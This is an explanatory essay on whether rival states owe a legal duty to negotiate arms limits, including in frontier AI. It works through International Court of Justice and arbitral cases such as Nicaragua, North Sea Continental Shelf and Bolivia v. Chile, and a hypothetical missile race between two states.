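# The duty to negotiate limits on an arms race: international law, the International Court of Justice and frontier AI

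## Background: how international law binds states, and their freedom to arm

International law is the body of rules that bind states in their dealings with one another, on matters such as borders, trade, the treatment of diplomats and the use of force. States make nearly all of these rules themselves, because no parliament has authority over them. A duty to negotiate is a legal obligation to enter and pursue talks in good faith on a defined subject, whether or not the states must also reach agreement. Good faith means carrying out obligations sincerely and in line with their purpose. It is unsettled whether rival states owe each other such a duty when they compete in weapons, or in a technology with military uses such as advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Any answer has to start from how a state becomes bound by an international rule, and from its wide freedom to arm until then.

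### No world legislature

The General Assembly of the United Nations (UN), where each of the 193 member states has one vote, is the nearest thing to a world parliament. Under the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty of 1945, the Assembly may discuss almost any question of peace and security and make recommendations, but it cannot legislate. Even if every member but one voted for a limit on some weapon, the vote alone would not legally bind any member, including those that voted for it.

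The Security Council has more power, because all UN members have agreed under Article 25 of the Charter to carry out its decisions. Once the Council has found a threat to the peace, it can impose economic sanctions or use force, and on a broad reading of those powers it could order a particular state to stop building a weapon. But a decision of substance needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, including those of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. These are also the five recognised nuclear-weapon states under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). So some of the states best able to run an arms race can each veto a limit on it. Each can also block an amendment to remove the veto, since Charter amendments take effect only when two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members, have ratified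 them.

### Treaty, custom and declaration

No legislature makes law for states, so they become bound mostly through their own acts. Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, lists the sources of international law. Lawyers widely regard this list as the most authoritative, according to *International Law*, a University of Groningen library guide.

A treaty generally binds only the states that have joined it, so a government that dislikes a proposed limit on its missiles can refuse to join.

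Customary law is unwritten and binds states generally. The Statute describes it as "a general practice accepted as law", which means that states must behave in a certain way and do so in the belief that the law requires it. If a hundred states have never built a long-range bomber because they cannot afford one, their practice is uniform but does not create a customary rule. Customary law does prohibit states from using force against another state and from intervening in its affairs. The International Court of Justice applied both prohibitions in its 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, and found by twelve votes to three that the United States had breached each of them.

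Article 38 also includes general principles of law. It lists court decisions and scholars' writings last, as aids to working out what the rules are.

A state can also bind itself by a unilateral declaration. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in its *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006). Under the first principle, a declaration may create a legal obligation if a state makes it publicly and shows a will to bind itself. Other states may then rely on the declaration and demand that the state respect it. By itself, the declaration creates no obligation for other states, so a government that promised in this way to stop developing a weapon would not oblige its rival to stop.

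A political promise does not legally bind a state. In 1979 the junta about to take power in Nicaragua indicated to the Organization of American States (OAS) that free elections would follow, and the US Congress later accused it of breaking "solemn commitments". The International Court of Justice saw nothing to prevent a state from binding itself even on a domestic matter such as its elections. But it found no legal instrument in which Nicaragua had done so, only an "essentially political pledge", and added that even a binding pledge would have been owed to the OAS, not to the United States. Similarly, a president who tells a summit that he favours arms talks has probably not legally bound his state to negotiate.

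### What the Court can decide, and for whom

The International Court of Justice (the Court, for short) has fifteen judges and sits in The Hague. It does two different jobs.

In a contentious case, the International Court of Justice decides a legal dispute between states. Only states can be parties, so companies and private citizens can neither sue nor be sued there. The judgment is final and binds only the parties, and only in that case. If the loser ignores it, the winner may turn to the Security Council under Article 94 of the United Nations Charter. A party to a dispute must abstain from some Council votes, but the Charter's wording does not extend that rule to votes under Article 94, so a permanent member could apparently veto the enforcement of a judgment against itself.

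The Court cannot summon anyone. It hears a contentious case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, meaning its power to decide. The International Court of Justice's *The Court at a glance*, a plain-language guide, has three ways of doing this:

- Two states with a quarrel can agree to submit it jointly.
- They may both belong to a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about that treaty to the Court. More than 300 treaties have one.
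- A state can declare in advance that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction towards any other state that has done the same, with reservations if it likes.

Consenting to a rule is separate from consenting to the Court's jurisdiction, so a state may owe an obligation that no court has the power to apply to it. In 2014, the Marshall Islands filed applications against nine nuclear-armed states. The International Court of Justice's *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016) records that six of the nine had not accepted its jurisdiction and did not do so when invited. Those six applications never became cases.

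A state that has accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice can find it hard to avoid a case later. The United States had accepted it by a declaration of 1946 and again in a 1956 treaty of friendship with Nicaragua. In November 1984 the Court ruled that both covered Nicaragua's claim. The United States replied in January 1985 that the ruling was "clearly and manifestly erroneous" and took no part in the merits phase that followed. The Court continued without it, which its Statute allows provided that the judges satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded in fact and law.

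The Court also gives advisory opinions. The General Assembly or the Security Council may ask it any legal question, and other authorised UN bodies may ask about matters within their own work. A single state cannot request an opinion. The Statute does not require the consent of the states whose conduct the question concerns, so an advisory opinion is an easier way to get an answer about powerful states that avoid litigation before the Court. The opinion is not binding, and the body that requested it decides what to do with it. It can still matter a great deal, because if the Court concludes that a rule of treaty or customary law exists, states owe whatever that treaty or custom already required of them, and they have the Court's interpretation of it. The Court's fullest statement on negotiating nuclear disarmament, from 1996, is an advisory opinion.

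### The starting rule: a state may arm as it likes

Nicaragua's case grew out of the fall of President Somoza in 1979, after which the Sandinista front led a new government. The United States at first gave that government aid, but by 1981 had turned against it, and went on to train, arm and finance the contras, the armed opposition. One of its reasons was Nicaragua's military build-up, which the United States considered excessive and proof of aggressive intent.

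In paragraph 269 of the judgment, the International Court of Justice declined to assess the build-up. It called the allegation irrelevant because international law limits a sovereign state's level of armaments only through rules that the state itself has accepted, "by treaty or otherwise". The Court added that this principle applies to all states without exception.

The passage is brief, though it is often treated as a foundation. The Court cited no practice or precedent for the rule, and the United States was not there to argue against it. The judgment formally binds only the two parties. Still, the rule seems right because it follows from how obligations arise. Nicaragua has no legislature above it, so a cap on its army could only have come from a treaty, a custom or its own undertaking, and the Court identified none.

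The words "or otherwise" are ambiguous. They must cover binding declarations, and presumably custom. But custom binds states generally, including many that never expressly agreed to it, whereas paragraph 269 refers to rules "accepted by the State concerned". Perhaps a state accepts a custom by failing to object while it forms, or perhaps the Court wanted something closer to individual assent where weapons are at stake. The Court did not explain, so anyone who argues for a customary limit on arms has to address the ambiguity.

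Paragraph 269 is about levels of armaments, so the freedom to arm can coexist with a duty to negotiate limits. A state that must discuss a ceiling on its missiles need not give any up when talks open, and it may keep them all if honest talks fail. This compatibility does not show that the duty exists, and someone who claims that it does must still find it in a treaty, a custom or some other recognised source.

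The same judgment hints at how the two fit together, because the International Court of Justice (1986) denied that any general rule capped Nicaragua's arms but still directed Nicaragua and its adversary towards talks that covered arms. Near the end of the judgment, the Court recalled a further principle of customary law, that parties to a dispute, particularly one that endangers international peace, should seek a peaceful solution. It then pointed both governments to the Contadora process, a regional negotiation over Central America that had made considerable progress on texts about "arms control and reduction", among other subjects, and recalled the need to co-operate with it. In the final clause, all fifteen judges, including those who had dissented on the use of force, reminded the parties of their obligation to seek a peaceful settlement.

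It does not follow that two states must negotiate when they merely compete in weapons and have no legal dispute. Nicaragua and the United States were already in a dispute, with mines in Nicaraguan harbours, and both had declared full support for the Contadora process. The principle also lets states choose how to settle a dispute, and negotiation is only one option.

### What the Charter asks on armaments

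Three articles of the UN Charter mention armaments, but they give roles to UN bodies and do not expressly require states to negotiate limits. Under Article 11, the General Assembly may consider the principles "governing disarmament and the regulation of armaments" and make recommendations about them. Article 26 makes the Security Council responsible for drawing up plans for a system to regulate armaments, so as to keep the peace with the least diversion of the world's resources into weapons. Article 47 sets up a Military Staff Committee of the permanent members' chiefs of staff or their representatives to advise the Council on military matters, including the regulation of armaments and "possible disarmament".

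None of the three obliges a member state to hold fewer weapons, stop developing new ones or discuss either with a rival. The only firm duty is in Article 26, which requires the Council to prepare plans and submit them to the members. The article does not oblige the members to adopt those plans.

The United Nations Charter contains no duty to negotiate limits on arms. The omission seems deliberate, or at least hard to attribute to loose drafting, because the Charter does impose duties to negotiate on other subjects. Under Article 43, the agreements by which members place troops at the Security Council's disposal "shall be negotiated as soon as possible". Under Article 33, the parties to a dispute that could endanger peace "shall" seek a solution by negotiation or another peaceful means. The general promise of good faith in Article 2 does not create a duty to negotiate on arms, since it concerns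 only the obligations that members have assumed under the Charter.

The Council has done little with its own task. PeaceLink's *Article 26*, an advocacy text, even calls the task entirely neglected. The Assembly has done much more. Its first resolution, in January 1946, created a commission on the problems of atomic energy, and by 1954 it was calling for a convention on nuclear disarmament. In 1978 it set up the present disarmament machinery, including the negotiating committee that became the Conference on Disarmament, which had 65 members when the International Court of Justice reviewed this history in 2016. States thus have a standing forum for negotiating limits on arms, but the Charter does not oblige them to use it.

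### Arms race, arms limitation, disarmament and frontier AI

The Charter's separate mention of regulating arms and of disarmament reflects a real difference, and people who discuss arms races often blur it.

No treaty defines an arms race. The term usually means that rival states expand or improve their military capabilities in response to each other, as Britain and Germany did by building battleships before 1914. Arms limitation means agreed ceilings or bans on the types, numbers or development of weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleship tonnage of five naval powers but let each keep a fleet. Disarmament goes further and eliminates weapons that states already hold. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires its members to destroy their chemical weapons.

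Rivals can end an arms race without disarming. If both agree to build no more warheads, the race ends, but they keep their existing warheads. The distinction matters legally because Article VI of the NPT lists the end of the nuclear arms race and nuclear disarmament as separate subjects of negotiation.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A model at the frontier this year may be unremarkable two years later. A single general-purpose model can write software, translate documents, sort through intelligence reports or help plan a cyberattack, though nobody designed it as a weapon. Two states may compete in frontier AI for commercial reasons, military reasons or both, and it is not obvious that a model counts towards a state's "level of armaments". A limit on frontier AI would also be harder to measure than a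 limit on battleships, which inspectors can count. It would need a different unit, such as the computing power used in training or the abilities a finished model shows in tests.

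## What a duty to negotiate requires of a state

International courts and tribunals worked out what a duty to negotiate requires through disputes about a railway, a lake, a stretch of seabed and a country's name. None of these disputes concerned weapons, but the judges framed their tests in general terms, so it seems reasonable to apply them to arms talks. The tests apply only once a duty to negotiate exists. Bolivia lost its case against Chile in 2018 because the International Court of Justice found that Chile had no such duty.

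### A duty to try, without a duty to agree

The First World War destroyed a section of the railway from Vilna (now Vilnius) to the Baltic port of Libau, and that section stayed closed after a Polish general occupied Vilna in 1920. In December 1927 Lithuania and Poland accepted a resolution of the Council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, recommending that they negotiate directly to restore good relations. Their talks in 1928 made no progress on the railway. Poland then argued that by accepting the resolution the two governments had promised to reach an agreement as well as to negotiate, and that Lithuania therefore had to reopen the line.

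The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the present Court, rejected this argument in *Railway Traffic Between Lithuania and Poland* (1931), an advisory opinion requested by the League's Council. It held that the two governments had to enter into negotiations and "to pursue them as far as possible, with a view to concluding agreements". But an obligation to negotiate did not imply an obligation to agree, so Lithuania could keep the line closed. The decision was unanimous, and *Equal Justice* (1931), a news item in The Spectator, pointed out that the Polish judge had joined it.

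The Permanent Court did not decide whether Lithuania had negotiated properly, because the Council had asked only whether Lithuania had to open the line. Lithuania had told the Court that it would keep the line closed as a peaceful reprisal until an arbitrator or the Court settled who owned Vilna. That position is hard to reconcile with pursuing talks on the railway "as far as possible".

Lawyers distinguish an obligation of conduct, which requires a state to try, from an obligation of result, which requires it to succeed. A state that must try to catch pirates in its waters has an obligation of conduct, and it can comply even if some pirates escape. An obligation to pay a neighbour ten million dollars by June is one of result, so an honest effort to find the money is not enough. A duty to negotiate is normally an obligation of conduct, but in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons the Court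 also found an obligation to achieve a result.

Poland's argument also failed to distinguish clearly between two kinds of promise. An agreement to negotiate (*pactum de negotiando*) commits states to talks, while an agreement to conclude a treaty (*pactum de contrahendo*) commits them to the treaty itself. Mik (2020, *Polish Yearbook of International Law*) treats both as limits on a state's freedom to negotiate and conclude agreements, but the second limit is much tighter. If two states promise to conclude a treaty by June that caps each side at 100 bombers, neither may refuse to sign because it has changed its mind. If they promise only to negotiate a cap, they can fail to agree on one by June without either having done anything wrong. An agreement to conclude a treaty makes sense only when the states have settled the main terms, since otherwise nobody could say what a reluctant state had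 to sign.

### More than notice, less than a veto

Lake Lanoux lies in the French Pyrenees, and its water flows down the river Carol into Spain, where farmers use it for irrigation. France planned to dam the lake, send the water down another valley to generate electricity, and return an equal amount to the Carol through a tunnel before the river reached Spain. Spain argued that a border treaty of 1866, an additional act of the same date, and custom required France to get Spain's agreement before carrying out the works.

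In *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957), a five-member arbitral tribunal decided for France. It reasoned that requiring prior agreement would give the other state a "right of veto", because even an arbitrary refusal would block the state that wants to act. A restriction that severe would need clear and convincing evidence, and the tribunal found none in the treaty or in custom. States more often accept only an obligation to seek agreement in preliminary negotiations, and keep the power to act if those negotiations fail.

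A duty to negotiate is one of several duties that a state may owe a neighbour. Suppose a state wants to test a new missile near a border.

| Duty | What the state must do | Can the neighbour block the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | Tell the neighbour when and where the test will happen | No |
| Consult | Ask for the neighbour's views and take them into account | No |
| Negotiate | Look for terms that both can accept, such as a limit on the missile's range | No |
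| Obtain prior agreement | Get the neighbour's consent | Yes |

In practice, it is hard to separate consulting from negotiating. The 1866 act expressly required France to give notice of works on shared rivers and to allow for claims, so that both sides could protect their interests. The Arbitral Tribunal held that France could not treat these duties as a formality, such as by merely taking note of Spanish complaints. It had to consider Spain's interests, try to satisfy them as far as its own interests allowed, and show that it genuinely wanted to reconcile the two. France also could not avoid these steps by asserting that the works would do no harm, because the state that might be affected is the judge of its own interests.

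France had done enough. It first offered money instead of returning the diverted water, then offered to return part of the water, and then all of it. In 1955 it guaranteed a minimum of 20 million cubic metres, and in 1956 it offered to time the flow to suit Spanish irrigation. The head of the Spanish delegation replied that Spain could not accept any solution that took the water out of its natural course. France kept to the diversion and turned down two alternative schemes that Spain was ready to accept. The tribunal held that France was free to prefer its own scheme as long as it took reasonable account of Spanish interests. The two governments' later treaty on the project, the *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government*, reproduced by the International Water Law Project, requires the French electricity company to return as much water as it diverts.

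### When negotiations are "meaningful"

France changed its offer several times, so the arbitrators did not have to decide how to treat a state that never changes its position. That problem arose in the North Sea, where West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands disagreed about how to divide the continental shelf, the seabed that extends from their coasts. Denmark and the Netherlands insisted on a line equally distant from the nearest points of the two coasts concerned, which would have left West Germany with a much smaller area because its coast curves inwards.

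After talks in 1965 and 1966 failed, the three governments asked the International Court of Justice which rules applied to the North Sea continental shelf. They promised that they "shall delimit" the shelf "by agreement" once it had ruled. In *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969), the Court called this an obligation to negotiate, although the words alone could be read as a promise to conclude a treaty.

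Paragraph 85 of the judgment contains the best-known test of that obligation. The parties must negotiate with a view to agreement, not merely go through a formal process. They must conduct themselves so that "the negotiations are meaningful", which is not the case when either side "insists upon its own position without contemplating any modification of it".

The Court found that the failed talks had not met this test, though it did not accuse Denmark and the Netherlands of dishonesty. The two states had been convinced that the law already bound West Germany to the equidistant line, so they saw no reason to depart from it. By eleven votes to six, the Court held that the equidistance method was not obligatory and set out the principles for dividing the shelf. The parties were then to negotiate again on that basis.

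The same reasoning would apply to arms talks. A government that has accepted a duty to negotiate a limit on its weapons cannot reject every proposal simply by citing its freedom to own them.

The word "contemplating" makes the test milder than it first appears, because a state can contemplate a change, find good reasons against it and keep its position. The test is also hard to apply, because judges cannot observe what a government contemplates and must infer it from signs such as whether the government answers proposals, gives reasons or drafts alternatives.

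The North Sea states also had some legal guidance on what to agree. The law of the continental shelf required an equitable division, and the Court listed factors to consider, including the shape and length of the coasts. States that negotiate a cap on missiles may have no such standard for deciding what number is fair. A court would then have little to judge except how each side behaved.

### Proving bad faith

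Greece objected to its northern neighbour, now called North Macedonia, naming itself the Republic of Macedonia. In an Interim Accord of 1995, the two states agreed to continue talks on the name under UN auspices, and Greece promised, with one exception, not to object if North Macedonia applied to join international organisations. In 2008 Greece objected to North Macedonia's admission to NATO, and North Macedonia took Greece to the Court. One of Greece's defences was that North Macedonia had failed to negotiate in good faith.

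In *Application of the Interim Accord* (2011), the International Court of Justice held that the accord's article on negotiations implicitly required good faith, although the article did not mention it. In paragraph 132 of the judgment, the Court brought together its earlier tests and added that each party should give reasonable regard to the other's interests.

The same paragraph sets a high standard of proof, which the Court took from a 1925 arbitration between Chile and Peru. A state that alleges bad faith must show "something more" than the failure of particular negotiations. It may use circumstantial evidence, but the evidence must be clear and convincing, and "disputable inferences" are not enough.

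Greece did not meet that standard. The two sides had failed to agree in sixteen years, but the International Court of Justice said that it could not measure good faith by the result. Leaders on both sides had made inflexible public statements, which the Court said raised concerns, but the UN mediator believed that both were negotiating in earnest before the NATO summit. North Macedonia had been willing to put one compromise, "Republic of Macedonia (Skopje)", to a referendum, but Greece rejected that name. Greece had also shifted its position in 2007, accepting that the name could include "Macedonia" as part of a compound. By fifteen votes to one, the Court found that Greece had broken its promise not to object to North Macedonia's admission to NATO.

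The judgment suggests that fairly little openness is enough to protect a state from a finding of bad faith. A government that wants to stall could exploit this by showing some flexibility from time to time. If bad faith were easier to establish, though, each side could call the other's unwelcome terms bad faith and use them as an excuse to break its own promises, which is close to what Greece was trying to do.

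### What counts as breach

From these four cases, the main signs that a state has breached a duty to negotiate are:

- It refuses to start. The duty described in 1931 begins with entering into negotiations.
- It breaks off the talks without a good reason.
- It causes abnormal delay, for example by repeatedly cancelling meetings or leaving letters unanswered.
- It disregards the agreed procedure, for example by refusing to see a mediator whom both sides had accepted.
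- It systematically refuses to consider the other side's proposals or interests.

All but the first of these signs appear in a list the Arbitral Tribunal gave in 1957. It refers to an "unjustified" breaking off of talks, "abnormal" delay and "systematic" refusals. Because of these qualifiers, a government that postpones one session for an election, or rejects two drafts after studying them, has probably not breached the duty.

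A state does not breach the duty merely by failing to reach agreement, even after many years, or by bargaining hard. It may open with an ambitious demand, prefer its own draft and refuse a concession that would harm its interests too much. It also need not negotiate indefinitely. The International Court of Justice recalled in 2011 that the duty does not always require lengthy negotiations, although no case sets a minimum length.

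### A worked example: building during the talks

Suppose two states, Arden and Brevia, each have 200 long-range missiles. A treaty obliges them to negotiate a cap on these missiles but does not require them to stop building in the meantime. Over three years, Arden's delegates attend all twelve meetings. Brevia proposes a cap of 200 for each side, then 300, then 400, and a mediator suggests 350. Arden rejects every proposal and makes none of its own. Meanwhile, it builds another 300 missiles, bringing its total to 500.

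Under the 1931 test, Arden has entered into negotiations, but it is much less clear that it has pursued them "as far as possible", because attending talks does little by itself to bring an agreement closer.

Arden has avoided three of the faults on the 1957 list, since it has not broken off the talks, delayed them or ignored the procedure. It may still have systematically refused to consider Brevia's proposals, but rejecting them does not prove this. If Arden's experts studied each text and explained that a third state's missiles made 400 too few, Arden has considered the proposals. If its delegates read out the same one-line refusal at every meeting, it probably has not. Either way, Arden's position is weaker than that of France, which improved its offer several times while keeping to its own scheme.

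The 1969 test is the hardest for Arden to meet. If Arden will not accept a cap at any number, it is refusing to negotiate what it promised to negotiate, and the talks cannot be meaningful. It would not help Arden to point out that international law lets it own as many missiles as it likes, since Denmark and the Netherlands also thought the law was on their side.

Brevia would still have to prove its case to the standard the Court applied in 2011. Arden's twelve unexplained rejections and lack of any counter-proposal are circumstantial evidence that might together be enough. An internal Arden memo with instructions for the delegates to keep the talks going until the 500th missile was ready would be far stronger evidence. If Arden had made even one serious counter-proposal, such as a cap of 450, Brevia's claim would be much harder to win. On these facts, Arden is probably in breach if it gave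 no reasons for its refusals, but probably not if it gave serious ones.

Most of the case law suggests that a state does not necessarily act in bad faith by building weapons, such as the 300 new missiles, while it discusses limits on them. The Arbitral Tribunal said in 1957 that a state has to suspend the exercise of its powers because of a dispute only if it has assumed an obligation to do so. It also found no rule that forbids a state, acting to protect its legitimate interests, from putting itself in a position to injure a neighbour seriously. The arbitrators observed that the border treaties would have had to ban military works on both sides of the frontier if they had guaranteed equality in fact. These findings are consistent with the Court's later statement, in Nicaragua's case, that only rules a state has accepted limit its armaments.

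There is also a practical argument against an automatic freeze. If states had to stop all building whenever they negotiated, a state that was ahead could keep its lead by prolonging the talks. Its rival would have to choose between staying behind and walking out.

Brevia can reasonably reply that the 1969 test requires the parties to conduct themselves so that negotiations are meaningful, and that this conduct can include what a state does outside the talks. When the talks began, Arden had 200 missiles and could have accepted a cap of 300 without destroying any. Three years later, it would have to destroy 200 to comply. By building more missiles, Arden has made an agreement harder for itself to accept and given Brevia a reason to build more too.

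Greece made a similar argument in 2011, claiming that North Macedonia had made the talks pointless by continuing to use its constitutional name and persuading other states to recognise it under that name. The International Court of Justice found that Greece had not proved bad faith, but its reasons dealt with proposals and statements about the name. It did not say whether conduct outside the talks could ever amount to bad faith, so a court could still accept the argument on different facts.

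The 1957 award was not a full test of the point either. France had largely held off while the two sides talked, and in October 1955 it told Spain that it had suspended some ancillary works until the next meeting. The arbitrators were ruling on a project France wanted to carry out, so they did not have to judge a state that rushed to finish its works before the talks ended.

The better view seems to be that building missiles during talks can be evidence of bad faith but is not bad faith in itself. If Arden built at the pace it had planned before the talks, the new missiles would be weak evidence. The evidence would be much stronger if Arden tripled production as soon as Brevia proposed a cap, then rejected each cap because it already had more missiles than the cap allowed. No court has ruled on such facts, so this is a prediction.

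States can avoid the uncertainty with a standstill, an express promise not to build while they negotiate. The Arbitral Tribunal regarded such promises as normal and as necessary for a favourable climate, but it would not presume that they last until the parties agree. In 1949 the French and Spanish delegates had set up a commission of engineers to study the matter and accepted that nothing would change at the lake until their governments jointly decided otherwise. The commission achieved nothing, and the tribunal held that the promise had lapsed along with the commission, because an indefinite promise would have given Spain a veto that the treaty did not give it. Arden and Brevia would therefore do well to specify in writing what their standstill covers and when it expires.

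Even if Brevia did prove bad faith, it might not get the talks it wanted. According to the International Court of Justice, bad faith by one side would justify the other in claiming release from its own obligation. The Court could also declare that Arden had breached its duty, but it could not set the number of missiles, because Arden had never promised to agree to one.

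## What can create a duty to negotiate

Arden owed Brevia a duty to negotiate because both had joined a treaty that imposed one. Most rivals have no such treaty with each other, so any duty to negotiate would have to come from another source. In *Obligation to Negotiate Access to the Pacific Ocean (Bolivia v. Chile)* (2018), the International Court of Justice considered eight possible sources and found, by twelve votes to three, that none obliged Chile to negotiate.

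### A century of talks about a coast

Bolivia had more than 400 km of Pacific coast when it became independent in 1825. Chile occupied that coast in a war that began in 1879, and in a 1904 peace treaty Bolivia recognised it as belonging to Chile "absolutely and in perpetuity". Under the treaty, Chile paid for a railway from the port of Arica to the plateau of La Paz and gave Bolivia free commercial transit through Chilean territory and ports.

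Bolivia kept asking for a coast of its own. Chilean governments often said they were willing to discuss one, and sometimes did. In 1975 Chile offered to cede a strip of land north of Arica in exchange for an equal area of Bolivian territory. A 1929 agreement required Peru's consent, but Peru instead proposed that the three countries share sovereignty over part of the area. Neither Bolivia nor Chile accepted this, and in 1978 Bolivia suspended diplomatic relations with Chile. Later talks collapsed in 1987 and 2011.

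Bolivia sued Chile in 2013, claiming that Chile had to negotiate with it in order to reach an agreement on "sovereign access" to the sea, meaning access through territory that would belong to Bolivia. Bolivia did not claim a right to the coast itself.

The International Court of Justice started from the freedom of states to open or end negotiations. States can give up that freedom by agreement, but a duty to negotiate must be proved in the same way as any other legal obligation. Merely negotiating on a subject does not create the duty. If the alleged source is an agreement, the words used, the subject and the conditions of the talks must show that the parties intended to be legally bound. If no express words show this intention, a court can still infer it from an objective examination of all the evidence.

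### Minutes, notes and joint declarations

Bolivia relied mainly on documents that diplomats and presidents had exchanged or issued together. Such documents can be binding agreements, whether they are minutes of a meeting, a pair of letters or a joint communiqué. States can even make agreements tacitly, although the evidence for a tacit agreement must be "compelling".

In 1920 Chile's envoy in La Paz stated that Chile was willing to seek a way for Bolivia to acquire its own access to the sea, and the two sides recorded their discussions in minutes. The Court has held in another case that signed minutes can be an agreement if they list commitments the parties have accepted, but the 1920 minutes listed none. Bolivia's foreign minister also stated, near the end of the discussions, that the declarations created no rights or obligations, and Chile's envoy did not contradict him.

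Bolivia had a better argument based on two diplomatic notes from June 1950. Its ambassador proposed that the governments "formally enter into direct negotiations" to obtain sovereign access to the Pacific for Bolivia. Chile's foreign minister replied that his government was "open formally to enter into a direct negotiation" to find a formula that would give Bolivia this access and Chile compensation other than land.

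When states conclude a treaty by exchanging notes, the second note normally repeats the text of the first and accepts it. The Court found that the notes between Bolivia and Chile differed in wording and in position. Neither stated that the exchange would be binding, and Bolivia had not otherwise shown that the two governments agreed it would be. In any case, the Court found, Chile had expressed only a willingness to negotiate. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge ad hoc Daudet* (2018) calls this treatment of the wording overly formalistic, since both notes referred to direct negotiations and to the same goal. That criticism has merit, but the Court's separate finding on willingness would still defeat the claim.

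In 1975, the presidents of Bolivia and Chile signed a joint declaration at Charaña, resolving to "continue the dialogue" on vital issues, including Bolivia's lack of a coast. The International Court of Justice accepted that such a document could be a treaty if the presidents had shown an intention to be bound. It concluded that this one was political, because it emphasized fraternity and solidarity and did not specifically mention sovereign access to the sea. In 1977, the two countries' foreign ministers referred to negotiations for a sovereign outlet to the Pacific, but the Court noted that they only reaffirmed the need to continue negotiating and did not mention an obligation to do so. The documents from 1986 onwards were vaguer. In 2006, for example, officials put the "maritime issue" on a thirteen-point agenda, and the Court held that merely listing a topic does not oblige anyone to negotiate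 on it.

The Court described the negotiations that followed the Charaña declaration as "meaningful", the word it had used in 1969 for talks that satisfy a duty to negotiate, but it still found no such duty. A state can therefore negotiate as a duty would require without being bound by one, and it is free to stop negotiating.

### Public statements

Bolivia also argued that Chile had bound itself unilaterally, through statements by its presidents and ministers. The main precedent was *Nuclear Tests*, a pair of 1974 judgments. Australia and New Zealand had sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and other senior officials announced that the 1974 series of atmospheric tests would be the last. The Court held that these statements were legally binding and that it therefore had nothing left to decide.

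In 2018 the International Court of Justice repeated the rule from those judgments that a public declaration binds a state if the state intended to be bound, even if it made the declaration outside any negotiation. Judges determine that intention from what the state said and the circumstances in which it said it.

Chile's statements did not meet this test. In 1951 its president said he was willing "to give an ear to any Bolivian proposal" about the coast Bolivia had lost. In 1975 General Pinochet, then Chile's ruler, spoke of an "unchanging purpose of studying" with Bolivia the obstacles to that country's development. The Court read these as expressions of willingness and found no evidence that Chile had meant to take on an obligation. The contrast with France seems fair, because French officials had said what France would stop doing and when, whereas Chilean officials had mostly described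 an attitude, which a later government could change.

Arden's president probably creates no duty by saying that she is ready to discuss missiles with Brevia at any time. She probably does create one if she publicly declares that Arden undertakes to open talks on a cap by 1 March and considers itself legally bound to do so. The same test applies to what governments have said about AI.

Chile objected that nobody can unilaterally promise to negotiate, because a commitment to negotiate entails obligations on both sides. The Court did not rely on this argument, which seems too broad. Arden can promise to attend talks, make proposals and consider the replies even if Brevia owes nothing in return, although the talks cannot take place if Brevia stays away.

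Bolivia's best evidence of a unilateral promise may have been a letter that Pinochet sent to the Bolivian president in January 1978. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Salam* (2018) points to its phrase "negotiations that we are committed to", which the majority did not discuss in its reasons on unilateral statements. In 1933, the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to a statement by its foreign minister about Greenland, and Salam considered that statement less precise and less forceful than Pinochet's words. But a letter between presidents is not obviously a public declaration. Salam also accepted that the undertaking was limited, since Pinochet was willing to negotiate only on the basis Chile had already proposed.

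### Silence, reliance and expectation

Under the doctrine of acquiescence, a state's silence can count as consent, but only if another state's conduct called for a response. When Bolivia signed the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1984, it made a declaration that mentioned negotiations to restore its outlet to the Pacific. Chile did not reply. The International Court of Justice held that Chile did not need to, because Bolivia had not alleged in the declaration that Chile was obliged to negotiate. A state that wants its rival's silence to count should therefore state its legal claim expressly.

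Estoppel prevents a state from going back on a clear representation if another state has relied on it to its own detriment, or to the advantage of the state that made it. Bolivia argued that estoppel obliged Chile to negotiate even if Chile had never intended to bind itself. The Court rejected this argument because Chile had repeatedly represented that it was willing to negotiate, not that it was obliged to, and Bolivia had not shown that it changed its position in reliance on Chile's representations. Daudet agreed, although he thought that Chile had been inconsistent.

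An arms race could produce better facts for estoppel than Bolivia had. Suppose Arden tells Brevia, clearly and consistently, that it accepts a duty to negotiate a cap, and Brevia scraps fifty missiles because it believes this. Brevia can then point to a military loss, which Bolivia could not do.

Bolivia also relied on legitimate expectations, an idea found in arbitrations between foreign investors and host states, where tribunals apply treaty clauses promising "fair and equitable treatment". It argued that Chile had frustrated hopes that Chile itself had encouraged. Chile replied that Bolivia was trying to avoid having to prove the reliance that estoppel requires. The Court found that the investment awards did not establish a principle in general international law that legitimate expectations can create an obligation.

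### The Charter and calls from international organisations

Under Article 2(3) of the UN Charter, members "shall" settle their international disputes by peaceful means. Article 33 lists the means, starting with negotiation. Bolivia argued that the two articles together create a general duty to negotiate any pending issue between states, even if the issue is not a legal one and does not endanger peace.

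The International Court of Justice rejected this reading because neither article singles out negotiation. Article 33 also lists enquiry, mediation, conciliation, arbitration, judicial settlement, regional bodies and other peaceful means of the parties' choice. The General Assembly had taken the same view in its Manila Declaration, which refers to the "free choice of means". The Court said that parties to a dispute often negotiate "but have no obligation to do so". The Charter of the Organization of American States (OAS) has a similar list, and Bolivia's argument from that charter failed for the same reason.

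This is a serious obstacle to deriving a duty to hold arms talks from the UN Charter. Even if two rivals are already in a dispute, one of them can decline direct talks and propose a mediator. It is less clear that a state could refuse every peaceful means on offer, because a right to choose among methods does not obviously include a right to use none. The Court did not have to consider this question, and even a state that lost on it might still be free to choose arbitration over talks.

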